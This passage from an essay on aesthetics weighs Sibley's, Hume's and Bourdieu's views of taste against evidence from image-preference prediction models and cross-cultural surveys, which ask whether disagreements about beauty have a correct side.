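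A preference predictor is not a clear counterexample, even though it starts from a purely non-aesthetic description, the colour values of pixels. It scores how much people will like an image, not whether the image is delicate, and it is often wrong. Its success also doesn't give anyone a rule they could state and apply.

Sibley accepted that someone without taste could collect generalisations and often say the right thing by shrewd guessing. But he thought this person could never be confident, because a slight change in the object might make the guess wrong. Models that predict preferences have failed in much the same way when researchers trained image generators to raise the scores these models give.

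Ryu and Yanaka's results also fit Sibley's view, because a short list of named attributes left much of people's taste in artworks unexplained. This support is weak, though, because a longer list might explain the rest, whereas Sibley claims that no list would ever be long enough.

If a future network matched good critics' use of "delicate" on every new painting, it would show that something without taste can apply the word reliably, contrary to what Sibley expected of his guesser. It wouldn't refute his claim about meaning, because even a perfect correlation doesn't guarantee that the word applies. Researchers would also have needed people with taste to label the training data.

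Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, describe a view they associate with Sibley and the philosopher Arnold Isenberg. On this view, a critic who gives reasons is pointing out features of a work in the hope that the listener will come to see it the same way, rather than trying to prove a judgement. This makes the choice-blindness experiments less damaging to the idea that preferences can have reasons. People who explained a choice they hadn't made were wrong about what they had done, but a reason invented afterwards can still direct attention to something worth seeing.

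### Bourdieu's explanation of shared taste

In *Distinction* (1979), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu drew on surveys from the 1960s that asked people in France which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. People with more education were more likely to accept cabbages or tree bark, and to dismiss a sunset as trite. Bourdieu argued that upbringing and schooling give people the tastes of their social class, and that these tastes then set classes apart. If he is right, taste could be highly regular, and predictable from a person's background, without being justified.

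The preference datasets offer little support for the predictive part of this theory, because what they record about raters explained very little of how individual ratings differed from the average. But the datasets measure social position crudely, and their raters probably vary less in background than the French population did. Some shared preferences may also be too widespread for class to explain. *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (2025) studied 4,835 people in 10 countries and reports some universal patterns in preferences for things like shapes, colours and melodies.

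Even a strong link with social position wouldn't prove that a taste was unjustified. People with more schooling also know more astronomy, and what they know is still true. Hume and Bourdieu would both expect trained people to prefer different pictures from untrained people and to agree more among themselves. Hume would say that training helps people notice what is in the work, while Bourdieu would say that it teaches them the preferences of a class. Records of choices can't show which explanation is right.

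Evidence like the key in the barrel would help, because it would show that trained people detect something real that others miss. But it would not settle whether taste is arbitrary, since people could agree that the wine tasted of leather and iron and still disagree about whether wine is better without those flavours.

Cova and colleagues suggest that people could distinguish good taste from bad without believing in aesthetic truths. Someone might call a preference good taste because it reveals a trait they admire, such as intelligence. This resembles Bourdieu's view. In support, Cova and colleagues cite a study of guilty pleasures in which people's guilt about enjoying a work depended on what the enjoyment revealed about their morals and intellect, not on whether they thought the work was poor. However, feeling guilty about a preference isn't quite the same as judging it to be in bad taste.

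### Do people think that taste can be mistaken?

Hume and Kant both assumed that people ordinarily treat some judgments of beauty as better than others. Cova and colleagues tested a version of this assumption with 2,392 people in 19 countries. Each person described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all. These were their answers about who was correct:

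| Answer | Share of people |
|---|---|
| One is correct and the other is not | 7% |
| Both are correct | 41% |
| Neither is correct, and it makes no sense to talk about correctness | 52% |

The first answer was the least popular in every region, though its share ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22.0% in South and Southeast Asia. Regions differed more over the other two answers. In East Asia, 54.0% of people answered that both were correct, while in South America 68.8% answered that neither was.

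Careless answers don't seem to explain the result. The participants also tried three puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Of those who got none right, 10.9% said that only one side was correct, compared with 4.8% of those who got all three right. Even among people who were studying or had trained in philosophy, only 17% chose that answer.

The wording is a more serious concern, because two people who say they "find" different things beautiful can both be telling the truth about themselves. Cova and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 214 people in the United States. Some imagined two people who disagreed about whether a distant tower was round, with the disagreement also phrased in terms of what each person thought, and 70.2% said only one side was correct. For a disagreement about a painting, 13% said this. The figure rose to 23.3% when another group read the more direct claim "This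 painting is beautiful", so wording matters, but most people still didn't think one side had to be wrong.

Cova and colleagues argue that philosophers can no longer defend facts about beauty as the best explanation of why ordinary people think one side in a disagreement about beauty must be wrong, because most people don't think that. They don't claim to have shown that there are no such facts.

Contesi and colleagues reply that the traditional puzzle concerns a conflict between what people say and what they do. People say that there is no disputing about taste, then argue about films, defer to critics and dismiss some opinions as absurd. A questionnaire about correctness measures only what they say. Contesi and colleagues compare this conflict to racial bias, where many people sincerely reject racism but still pass over applicants with Black-sounding names.

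Pietroiusti's *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism* defends Cova and colleagues' interpretation of the philosophers they criticise. People may behave as if one side of a disagreement must be wrong because they consciously believe it, so a philosopher who describes this behaviour isn't necessarily saying that the belief is hidden. Nick Zangwill, one of those philosophers, explicitly says that when we judge something confidently, we think the opposite judgment would be incorrect. The survey counts against that claim, but it has less bearing on the conflict between people's words and behaviour, which Cova and colleagues accept still needs explaining.

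Andow (2022) found that people's answers also depend on the form of the question. In one experiment, 61 people read about John, who finds a car ugly, closes his eyes for a second, and then finds it beautiful, although nothing has changed. When they had to choose one description, only 7% said that exactly one of his judgments was right. But when they rated separate statements, 41% agreed at least somewhat that the car really was either beautiful or not, whatever John thought.

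Another of Andow's experiments tests an idea close to the argument from prediction. John now looks at a car similar to many that he finds beautiful. His eyesight and the viewing conditions are perfect, and he is "very predictable" in what he judges to be beautiful. Participants considered several ways in which his judgment might be mistaken, such as experiencing the car as beautiful when it is really ugly. Depending on the kind of mistake, 77% to 92% accepted that it was possible, about the same as for judgments of whether the car was large. Participants could say yes even if they thought a mistake was very unlikely, but most evidently didn't think that John's predictability guaranteed that he was right.
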